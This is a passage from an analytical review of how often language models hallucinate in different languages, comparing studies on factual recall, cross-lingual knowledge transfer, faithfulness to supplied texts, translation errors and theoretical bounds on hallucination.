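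The biographies are better evidence about the effect of language because their subjects are the same in every language. The 24-point gap between English and the low-resource languages is also several times the 5-point error that translation caused in Chinese in the *Multi-FAct* experiment. The other study is closer to how people use models in their own language, but its detector is too unreliable to rule out a moderate trend. Together, the results suggest the language gap is fairly small among high-resource languages and much larger for languages such as Swahili, at least for internationally famous subjects.

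### Model size and number of languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also concluded that smaller models hallucinate more. The difference was statistically significant across all their models together, but it did not hold in every family. The smaller model had the higher rate in the Llama and Qwen families, the two EuroLLM models did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one. All of these models are small, so the comparison covers a narrow range of sizes.

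Chataigner and colleagues compared a wider range of sizes, such as Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the larger model was more accurate in all three families. The claim that larger models are more accurate is therefore fairly well supported, although even the large models were less accurate in low-resource languages.

More surprisingly, models whose developers list more supported languages hallucinated more. EuroLLM, with 35 listed languages, had a higher rate than Gemma 2, which officially supports only English. The correlation was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.049. If these values come from an ordinary correlation test, they imply a sample of only five, so each model family was probably a single data point. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about zero to 0.99, and swapping one family for another could remove the effect.

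The number of listed languages is also a poor measure of how many a model was trained on. Meta officially supports eight languages in Llama 3 but trained it on more. The families differ in their training data and methods too, and any of these differences could explain Gemma's low rate. The researchers' second statistical model suggested that supporting many languages hurts small models more than large ones. But it covers the same few families, and repeated tests of one family don't show what would happen in another.

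By contrast, Chataigner and colleagues found that Aya and Qwen, which had extensive multilingual training, were more accurate than Llama in the languages they support. Neither study compared versions of the same model trained on different numbers of languages, so neither can show that adding languages causes hallucination.

### Which facts a model knows

*FactNet* tests GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B with questions about 2,000 facts from its database, divided into three tiers by language resources. The questions are built from English labels, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?" The experiment therefore compares facts rather than languages, because the tier describes where a fact comes from, not the language in which the model had to answer.

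| Model | Tier 1 (most resources) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 (fewest resources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

These rates are wrong answers as a share of attempted questions. GPT-4o's rate doubled between the first and third tiers even though the questions were in English. The paper's main text labels the first tier "English", which makes the results easy to misread as rates for different question languages. Elsewhere, the paper includes ten languages in that tier, among them German, Chinese and Korean.

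A person who asks about local subjects in a low-resource language could therefore get more false answers even from a model that works equally well in every language. Translating the question into English wouldn't remove this part of the problem, because the model still needs to have learned the fact.

Error rates also varied widely by type of fact. In the first tier, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 34% of questions about dates, 32% about relationships between people or organisations, 17% about quantities and 13% about places. It often confused related people or organisations, or gave a date of death instead of a date of birth.

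This is a problem for any study that writes separate questions for each language. If 60% of the questions in one language are about dates and 40% are about places, GPT-4o would get about 26% wrong, based on its error rates. With the proportions reversed, it would get about 21% wrong. The mix of questions alone would create a 4-point gap between two languages.

### The same fact in another language

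Researchers can isolate the effect of language by taking a fact that a model probably learned in one language and asking about it in others. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a test built at Google, does this for 12 languages. It uses articles that existed in only one of the 12 Wikipedias in July 2023, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

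Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added any context a foreign reader would need, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor*. They then checked machine translations into the other 11 languages. The test, usually written ECLeKTic, has 384 questions, or 4,608 including translations. A judge model with access to the article text grades the answers.

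The main score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language, where the article exists, and the target language, where the question is repeated. The transfer score is the same share, but only among questions that the model answered correctly in the source language. The first column below shows the model's accuracy in the source language, which is the main score divided by the transfer score.

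| Model | Correct in source language | Correct in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 7.1% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 1.6% | 17.2% |

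Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly answered 64% of the questions in their source language, but failed on about a third of those when they were asked in other languages. The small open models did much worse on both measures. They are similar in size to the larger models in the 30-language study, and one of them, Gemma 2 9B, is from a model family tested there. Their results make a home advantage in that study more plausible, since each of its questions came from the Wikipedia of the language in which the model had to answer.

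These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores also aren't hallucination rates, because the test marks each answer only as correct or not and gives "I don't know" the same score as an invented name.

Gemini 2.0 Pro's results varied a lot between language pairs. Facts transferred more easily between languages that share a script. They transferred between Indonesian and each of German, English, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese about as well as they did among those six languages, even though Indonesian is unrelated to them. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 79% of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred into Hindi only 60% of the time.

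Transfer scores for single language pairs are less reliable. The highest was 100%, from German to Indonesian, and the lowest was 23.5%, from Portuguese to Japanese. But the test has only 16 German questions and 28 Portuguese ones, and the score excludes those the model got wrong in the source language, so a few different answers could change these results considerably.

Larger models knew more facts but weren't always much better at transferring them between languages. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to over 70 billion parameters. The share of questions answered correctly in both languages rose with almost every increase in size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, then gained only about 7 points as size increased fivefold. In this family, the gap between languages would therefore remain even as the overall error rate fell.

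Without hints, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 34.5% of the questions right in both languages. A general reminder to use its knowledge of other languages made almost no difference. Telling it the source language raised the score to 41.4%, and giving it the article's title raised the score to 47.4%. When the model could read the article in its original language, it scored 94.3%. It could therefore understand the questions and write the answers in all 12 languages, and its main difficulty was recalling the fact.

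The test assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means the model saw little about the subject in that language. This won't always be true, because news sites or fan pages may cover the subject, and in those cases the test would understate the difficulty of transfer. Subjects with an article in only one language may also be too obscure to matter, so the researchers built a second test of 964 questions from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 68% of its knowledge on this test, compared with 65% on the main one, so the difficulty isn't limited to obscure subjects.

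### How abstention lowers the share of wrong answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses the ECLeKTic questions. It records abstentions separately and publishes the results in system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 12.1% of the model's answers were wrong and 55.2% were "Unsure", which leaves 32.7% correct. Its share of wrong answers was the lowest of the models compared.

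The wrong share of 12.1% is low for such a difficult test mostly because the model often abstained. The table below compares it with GPT-4o's results on the *FactNet* questions, converted to shares of all questions. Because the two tests have different questions, the table can't show which model knows more, but it does show how differently they behave when they don't know the answer.

| | GPT-4o, tier 1 facts | GPT-4o, tier 3 facts | Mythos Preview, ECLeKTic |
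|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.0% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Wrong | 21.9% | 42.6% | 12.1% |
| Abstained | 2.1% | 3.5% | 55.2% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 22% | 44% | 27% |
| Wrong over all questions not answered correctly | 91% | 92% | 18% |

Mythos Preview had the fewest correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. It abstained on 82% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while GPT-4o abstained on less than a tenth of its own. If GPT-4o had abstained on 82% of such questions in the third tier, its share of wrong answers would have fallen from 43% to about 8% without any new knowledge. In practice, it would probably also have withheld some correct answers, because models identify their own errors imperfectly.

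When Mythos Preview did answer, it was wrong 27% of the time, more than twice the 12.1% figure. The online summary calls the model "well-calibrated", but showing that would also require knowing how many of the "Unsure" questions the model could have answered correctly.

GPT-4o's abstentions hardly increased as the facts became harder. Between the first and third tiers, the share of questions it failed to answer correctly rose from 24% to 46%, but the share it abstained on rose by only 1.4 points. Qwen 2.5 72B was similar, with abstentions rising from 1.9% to 3.2%. Users of both models therefore got almost no extra warning about facts from low-resource languages. The questions were in English, so these results don't show whether the models would abstain more if asked in Swahili.

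The overall ECLeKTic figures for Mythos Preview also leave that question open, because they combine all 12 languages. A model could give the same share of wrong answers in English and Hindi but know far fewer answers in Hindi and abstain more often there. Only one in twelve questions in the full test is in its source language, so the total mostly reflects how the model handles facts from another language. The difference between the 32.7% and the 70.2% that Mythos Preview got right on SimpleQA Verified, an English test, doesn't measure a language gap either, because the ECLeKTic questions are deliberately obscure.

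Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic has since released others, including Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, September 2026). Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer more often. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested on AA-Omniscience but ranked only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one.

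## Rates by language when models work from a supplied text

A model given the relevant document doesn't need to recall the facts, so any remaining errors probably come from misreading the document or failing to express the answer properly in the target language. On the ECLeKTic questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly three times as well with the article as without it.

Errors made when working from a supplied text are called faithfulness hallucinations. The language skills required depend on the task. Answering Icelandic questions about an Icelandic article requires both reading and writing Icelandic, while translating from English into Icelandic mainly requires writing it. A model that reads a language badly may also rely on its training data instead of the text.

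### Questions about a supplied article

Thoresen and Smart tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, uses questions about Wikipedia articles, and each correct answer appears word for word in the article. The models answered 1,000 questions per language, and a detector marked the unsupported tokens in their answers.

To create false answers for training the detectors, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini an article, a question and the correct answer, and told it to rewrite the answer so that it was wrong but plausible. It could change facts, dates or numbers, and it had to list the characters it changed. The researchers set the severity of each error at random on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.2, so most errors were meant to be subtle. They counted any token that overlapped a changed passage as unsupported. They then trained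 mmBERT-small, a small language model, to label tokens, using 4,000 rewritten answers per language and the 4,000 correct originals.

The table shows the share of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
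| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model had its lowest hallucination rate in English and its highest in Icelandic. Rates fell sharply with model size at first. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model's rate was less than half the smaller model's in Icelandic and less than a quarter of it in Danish. But the 70-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the 32-billion-parameter one. Rates per token followed the same order of languages, and the largest model's were 2% in English and 15% in Icelandic.

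Thoresen and Smart caution that the detectors may raise false alarms, especially in lower-resource languages, where the training data is noisier. They published detector scores for only two languages, with an F1 on unsupported tokens of about 87 for Danish and 86 for German. Those scores come from answers that GPT-5-mini rewrote to contain errors, and nobody checked the detectors against human labels. Errors that a model makes up on request may not be realistic enough to fool a reader, a risk that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge in their own test passages. Thoresen and Smart's caution about tokenizers also applies here, because more tokens per answer give a detector more chances to flag something.

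The smallest model's gap between English and Icelandic is probably not just the result of false alarms by the detector. It graded all five models in Icelandic and flagged only 18% of Cogito 32B's answers. If the detector wrongly flags a fixed share of sound answers, that share can't be much above 18%. Even at that rate, the smallest model would have hallucinated in about half of its Icelandic answers. This reasoning may not hold if the smallest model's answers were long or strange enough to confuse the detector more often. For the larger models, false alarms could account for most of the gap.

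*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), which used human annotators, found a different order of languages. Native speakers had written its questions separately in each of five languages. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, received up to five Wikipedia passages with each question, at least one of them relevant. Native speakers then judged every sentence of 250 answers per language. The second column below combines two of the published error categories, information that is missing from the passages and information that contradicts them. The French figure in the first column is also a sum of categories.

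| Language | All unsupported sentences | Added information or contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| German | 26.7% | 20.9% |
| Spanish | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| French | 37.8% | 20.9% |
| Hindi | 25.6% | 21.9% |

Hindi has the lowest rate if all unsupported sentences count, but English has by far the lowest if only invented or contradictory information counts. Most of the other English errors were faulty reasoning (10.0% of sentences) or subtle shifts in meaning (6.8%). In every other language, less than 2% of sentences had faulty reasoning.

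The English answers may simply have involved more reasoning. Annotators classed 41% of the English sentences as valid conclusions from the passages and 9% as direct paraphrases, compared with 6% and 41% of the Hindi sentences. Different people also judged each language and may have used the categories differently. With only 351 Hindi sentences and 400 English ones, the 6-point difference in the first column could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that models aren't always more faithful in English, but weak evidence that they are more faithful in Hindi.

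### Changing only the language of the passage

The MEMERAG questions differ between languages, so some sets may be harder than others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) avoided this by changing only the language of the supplied article. It used 150 articles from the online library of Jehovah's Witnesses, which publishes human translations in many languages that other tests leave out. The articles were in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, including Basque, Swahili, Nepali and Fon, a language of West Africa.

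The test covered five recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions, reference answers and replies were all in English, so the test measures how well models read a language but not how well they write it.

The score, Token-F1, measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is not a hallucination rate, because a reply loses points not only for inventing something but also for leaving something out or using different words.

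The main results come from questions that require inference or an overview of the article. The models' average score was 0.456 with the English articles and 0.078 lower (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084) with those in the 16 other languages, a drop of about 17%. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude Sonnet 5 also had the highest score in English.

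Scores across the 16 languages, with each counted equally, averaged 0.077 below English. Most of this gap also appeared in Portuguese, which scored 0.061 below English. Subtracting the Portuguese gap removes any drop that comes from reading a well-resourced language other than English, and leaves 0.016.

Part of that gap may come from the scoring. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the questions and reference answers for the main results from the English articles, so a model that reads the English version can copy the expected words. If the reference answer is "She left Rome at dawn", a model that reads the Portuguese article might reply "She departed Rome at daybreak", which is correct but scores 0.6 because it shares only three of the five words. Copying helps most when the article states the answer outright. On such questions, the gap was about twice as large as on questions about an article's purpose,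 after adjusting for the spread of scores.

The full gap of 0.078 therefore probably overstates how much understanding the models lose. The remaining 0.016 is a better estimate of how much more they lose in these languages than in Portuguese, but it leaves out any real difficulty they have with Portuguese.

The average of 0.016 hides large differences between languages. Compared with Portuguese, scores were 0.059 lower in Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 lower in Aymara and 0.043 lower in Fon, but 0.016 higher in Swahili. Swahili was among the languages with the least accurate biographies written from memory. Its good result here suggests that much of the difficulty in Swahili lies in knowledge or writing, although the models tested here are also much newer.

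The gap also tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. Da Silva and Eicher used a published scale that runs from class 0, with the fewest resources, to class 5. The average gap was 0.063 in class 4, 0.085 in class 1 and 0.104 in class 0, although Fon was the only language in class 0. Across 16 languages, including Portuguese, the correlation between class and gap was −0.59, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to −0.14, so the link is fairly clear but its strength is uncertain.

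A model may have seen some of the articles during training, which would let it answer without understanding the translation. The researchers therefore compared articles published before and after each model's training cutoff. The gap was 0.076 on the older articles and 0.086 on the newer ones. This is consistent with memorisation hiding some reading difficulty, but the interval for the difference between the two gaps just reaches zero. The paper also contradicts itself about a second statistical check, first reporting that it agreed and later that the statistical model failed to converge. The safer conclusion is that memorised articles didn't create the gap, since it was at least as large on new ones.

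To find out which errors lowered the scores, da Silva and Eicher had two judge models classify replies to 2,000 questions, in a sample that deliberately included many cases of possible loss. According to the main judge, 22.9% of the replies based on non-English articles left out part of the answer, 7.0% added something unsupported and 1.5% contradicted the reference, so incomplete answers were far more common than hallucinations. For Fon, unsupported additions rose to 11.6% and contradictions to 5.0%. These figures are rough, because human annotators agreed with each judge's category less than half the time.

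### Summaries in English and Chinese

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of the same 150 documents in English and Chinese. The documents included news stories, medical papers, government reports and meeting transcripts. GPT-4o translated the English originals into Chinese, a second model flagged doubtful sentences, and bilingual native speakers corrected them. Three people then checked each sentence of every summary for factual errors. The table gives the share of sentences with errors, calculated by subtracting the published faithfulness scores from 100%.

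| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 22.9% |

All six models had error rates 5.9 to 8.5 percentage points higher in Chinese. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but its gap of 7.7 points was slightly larger than the average for the others.

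In Min and colleagues' results, the share of sentences with errors was roughly 40% to 65% higher in Chinese than in English. They nevertheless conclude that faithfulness is a property of the model and doesn't depend on the language. They base this on the mix of error types, which was similar in both languages, but the mix can stay the same while the number of errors rises.

Some of the difference could come from the method. The Chinese documents were translations and may have been harder to summarise than documents originally written in Chinese. The annotators also read arguments generated by Llama 3.1 70B for and against each sentence. When Llama graded summaries by itself, its faithfulness scores correlated with human scores at 0.55 in English but only 0.41 in Chinese, so its arguments were probably less reliable in Chinese. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may have a smaller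 gap.

### Translation

In translation, the source text determines nearly everything the output should say. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) covered translation between English and 32 other languages, as well as 25 translation directions without English. According to Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination*, more than 10% of translations were hallucinated in some low-resource pairs, including English to Pashto, Tamil to English, and both directions between English and Welsh. In low-resource pairs, the models were less likely to repeat words endlessly and more likely to write text with little or no connection to the source.

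Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, found that newer language models scored close to zero on older tests of translation hallucination. The researchers, from Alibaba and Tianjin University, therefore built a harder one, HalloMTBench, by collecting failures:

1. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated about 4 million English texts into 11 languages, for a total of 16 million translations.
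2. Three judge models looked for hallucinations, and a translation went forward if at least two of them flagged it.
3. Professional linguists checked the flagged translations and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

The researchers then had 17 models translate the English texts behind these failures. Most models hallucinated on 33% to 58% of the texts, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model, hallucinated on 84%. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the lowest rates, close to 33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also judges, which may have helped them.

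Every text in the set had already caused at least one model to fail, so these rates are higher than in everyday use. Confirmed hallucinations made up about one in 3,000 of the original translations. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, among texts shorter than 50 characters.

The original 16 million translations are more useful for comparing languages because each language had the same number, about 1.5 million. The linguists confirmed 1,025 hallucinations in Portuguese, 784 in Japanese, 698 in Vietnamese and 51 in Chinese. That is about 69 per 100,000 translations in Portuguese and 3 in Chinese. Wu and colleagues class all 11 languages as high-resource, so the amount of available text is unlikely to explain this twentyfold difference.

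A better explanation is that the rates include output in the wrong language, which the paper counts as hallucination. Such output made up about two-thirds of the confirmed failures for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models often wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese, or Chinese instead of Japanese. An accurate Spanish translation departs from the instructions but contains no false statement. The paper also gives an example where the translation adds information missing from the source. "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying that the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a shopping site.

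Some of the wrong-language cases may not be errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked to translate "Small arms" and two dates into Japanese, and the researchers classed its output as Chinese. But the phrase it used, 小型武器, is also the normal Japanese term for small arms, and both languages write dates the same way. Counting only invented content would give a clearer picture of translation hallucination and could change how the languages rank.

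A newer dataset, *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), may allow better comparisons. Professional translators marked the hallucinated parts of 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, with about 8,000 to 10,000 per pair.

### Whether a supplied text narrows the gap

None of these studies tested the same models on the same questions in each language both with and without the text, so any comparison with answers from memory is approximate. In the biographies written from memory, 28% of claims were unsupported in English and 52% in low-resource languages, a gap of 24 points. With a supplied article, the four larger models in Thoresen and Smart's study had gaps of 16 to 24 points between English and Icelandic.

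The gap with English looks similar or slightly smaller in percentage points than in the biographies, but much larger in relative terms. The low-resource rate in the biographies was less than twice the English rate, while the Icelandic rate was at least six times the English one. The biography study counts claims and the Icelandic study counts answers, and false alarms may inflate the Icelandic rates. Still, the pattern would make sense if a supplied text removes most of the errors in English but a smaller share of those in Icelandic.

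A small experiment by da Silva and Eicher found a similar pattern. They gave four models 36 English questions without the accompanying articles, and the average score was 0.285. Adding the article in English raised the score by 0.147. The Portuguese and Swahili versions each raised it by about 0.09, the Aymara version by 0.026 and the Fon version by only 0.006.

In a separate test on 40 articles, da Silva and Eicher gave the models only the paragraphs relevant to each question. The gap with English grew from 0.118 to 0.146, so the difficulty wasn't just finding the right place in a long text.

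How much a supplied text helps depends on how well the model reads the language. For German or Chinese, the text probably removes most errors caused by missing knowledge, leaving a gap of a few points. For languages such as Fon and Aymara, the model may get little from the text, and supplying an English version, if one exists, would probably work better.

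## Why error rates can differ between languages

A model may hallucinate more in one language than in another because it never learned the relevant facts, or because it learned them but can't produce them in that language. These two causes require different kinds of tuning. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some errors in every language, even from a model trained only on true statements.

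### Facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often some models hallucinate. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

The model must also be calibrated, meaning that the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

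The argument works as follows:

1. Some true statements in real text concern facts that never appeared in the training data. Their share is roughly equal to the share of training statements whose fact appeared exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others probably haven't turned up yet.
2. A calibrated model gives these unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text.
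3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements.

In simplified form, the result is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. This is a rate over all questions, including those where the model abstains.

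The corrections matter when there is little data. For birthdays, the full formula subtracts 2/364 (about 0.5 percentage points) and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the second correction is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With 1 million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to 8%, and with 100,000 it disappears. The theorem guarantees fewer errors when there is less data, but a model trained on less data isn't necessarily more truthful.

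The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Post-training can therefore push the rate below the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

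### What the bound suggests about smaller languages

Neither paper compares languages, so applying the bound to different languages is an inference. Suppose a model learned each language separately, and 20% of the English birthday statements and 50% of the Swahili ones were the only mention of that birthday in their language. Ignoring the corrections, a calibrated model would be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions in English and 50% in Swahili.

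The prediction depends on how often texts repeat facts, not on how much text there is. A language with little text could still have a low share of once-seen facts if its texts often cover the same subjects. The theorem also assumes that people ask about subjects in the same proportions as the training text covers them. This might help explain why Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no link between language resources and hallucination when they took questions from each language's own Wikipedia.

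Knowledge shared between languages would weaken the prediction. The proof assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, calls "Regular Facts". But if the training data often gives a politician's birthday in English, the model has evidence for the same date in Swahili. If English text covers four-fifths of the facts missing in Swahili, and the model uses half of those, the share of facts it has to guess falls from 50% to 30%.

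Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found evidence of both repetition and sharing. They tested OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

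Frequency was a less reliable guide to individual facts. In Chinese, the best rule predicted a correct answer if at least 502 documents mentioned the subject and answer together, and it was right for 75% of the facts. Nearly all its mistakes were on 296 facts that the model answered correctly despite fewer mentions. Most of these facts seem to have transferred from English, where they are common, although such transfer was limited to certain kinds of fact, typically those involving names. Another training study, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), also found that facts transferred from English to Persian more often when English text mentioned their subjects more.

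The bound also leaves many of OLMo's errors unexplained. In English, the model got about 200 facts wrong even though at least 108 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of each. Some of those documents may not have stated the fact, but it's unlikely that most of these facts appeared only once. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear several times in its training data, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

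### Missing facts or failed recall

If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Arabic, it must have the fact stored somewhere. It may have learned the fact only in English, with nothing connecting it to the Arabic wording, so the fact is effectively missing in Arabic. Or the connection may exist but work unreliably. The evidence for this second explanation, failed recall, is strongest for large models and well-resourced languages.

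Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can use, but did not compare languages. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the missing detail after reading the preceding part of the article. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

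GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without extended reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. The best models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall of the rare ones was often more than 25 points worse.

The method probably exaggerates the difference between storage and recall. A model can pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks, with about a hundred words of context, but it must answer all four questions to pass the recall test. Even so, the results make it plausible that a model could store a fact but fail to recall it in another language, where the question looks even less like the original text.

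### Systematic errors and scattered answers

Asking a model the same question several times can also help show why it makes more errors in one language than another. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic errors, which they call bias, from answers that scatter around the right one, which they call variance. Their example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an organisation described in a Hindi article. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi. In Hebrew, its guesses could fall anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024 if it didn't recognise the name, but would cluster around 1992 if it were only less certain.

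Averaging or voting can distinguish scattered errors from systematic ones, because combining answers removes the scattered errors and reinforces the systematic ones. Suppose a model gives the right year in 40% of its Hebrew answers. If the other 60% are all different years, a vote among ten answers picks the right year about 95% of the time. If the other 60% are all the same wrong year, the vote picks that wrong year about 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer.

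Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in each language from five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic and a multiple-choice set that mixed languages. To average the ECLeKTic answers, most of which are text, the researchers converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. As they combined more answers, the results in the original language and the other languages became more similar. They estimate that the errors are unsystematic for about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the multiple-choice ones.

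Those percentages overstate the case because they include questions that the model answered the same way in both languages before voting. If answers to 20% of the multiple-choice questions differed before voting and 5% still differed afterward, a quarter of the differences would be systematic. The ECLeKTic average also combines eleven languages, so it could hide a consistent error in one of them. It is safer to conclude that scattered answers cause much of the gap in well-resourced languages. The researchers say their analysis may not apply to languages with little training data.

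Turning off the randomness in a model's answers doesn't have the same effect as voting. With its usual randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave founding years for Kreeda Bharti that averaged 1991.7. With randomness turned off, it answered 1986 every time. A model can therefore give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and a user who repeats the question to check the answer wouldn't discover the error.

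Giving models the question in several languages also helped. With five translations added, the share of ECLeKTic questions answered correctly in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on ECLeKTic was 38.4% when a model worked only in the language of the question and 50.6% when it explored 13 languages. Neither method supplied the missing facts, so the models must already have stored many of the answers.

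It is unclear why answers vary more in other languages, but names seem to be a large part of the problem. When Piratla and colleagues kept the names in translated questions in their original form, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. The models could apparently process the rest of the question but often failed to connect the translated name with information from their training.

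### What a model encodes and what it says

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tried to measure how much of the gap comes from each source. They gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half of them false, in English and seven other languages, and asked whether each was true. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the claim is true. If the probe succeeds where the model's verdict fails, the internal state contains useful information that the verdict doesn't reflect.

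The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The small mismatches come from rounding.

| | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.026 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.046 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.021 |

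Of the total gap of 0.046, 0.026 comes from weaker information inside the model and 0.021 from the model using that information less outside English. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic, where the model's verdicts scored 0.523, hardly better than guessing, while the probe scored 0.871.

The researchers then tried to correct the second part with RoSh, a method that shifts and rotates the model's internal state for each language, at up to three layers, to line up with the state for the same claims in English. A rotation preserves the distances between points, so it can't add information, only make existing information easier for the later layers to use. RoSh raised the average score outside English from 0.823 to 0.859 and closed an average of 75% of the gap. The small Llama model's score in Arabic rose to 0.841. When the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English claim,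 scores fell well below the starting point, so the improvement depends on correct pairing.

Most of the average gap comes from the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, which had gaps of 0.116 and 0.130. The other six averaged about 0.02. The split between 0.026 and 0.021 is also an average across all eight models, so it may not hold for the large ones.

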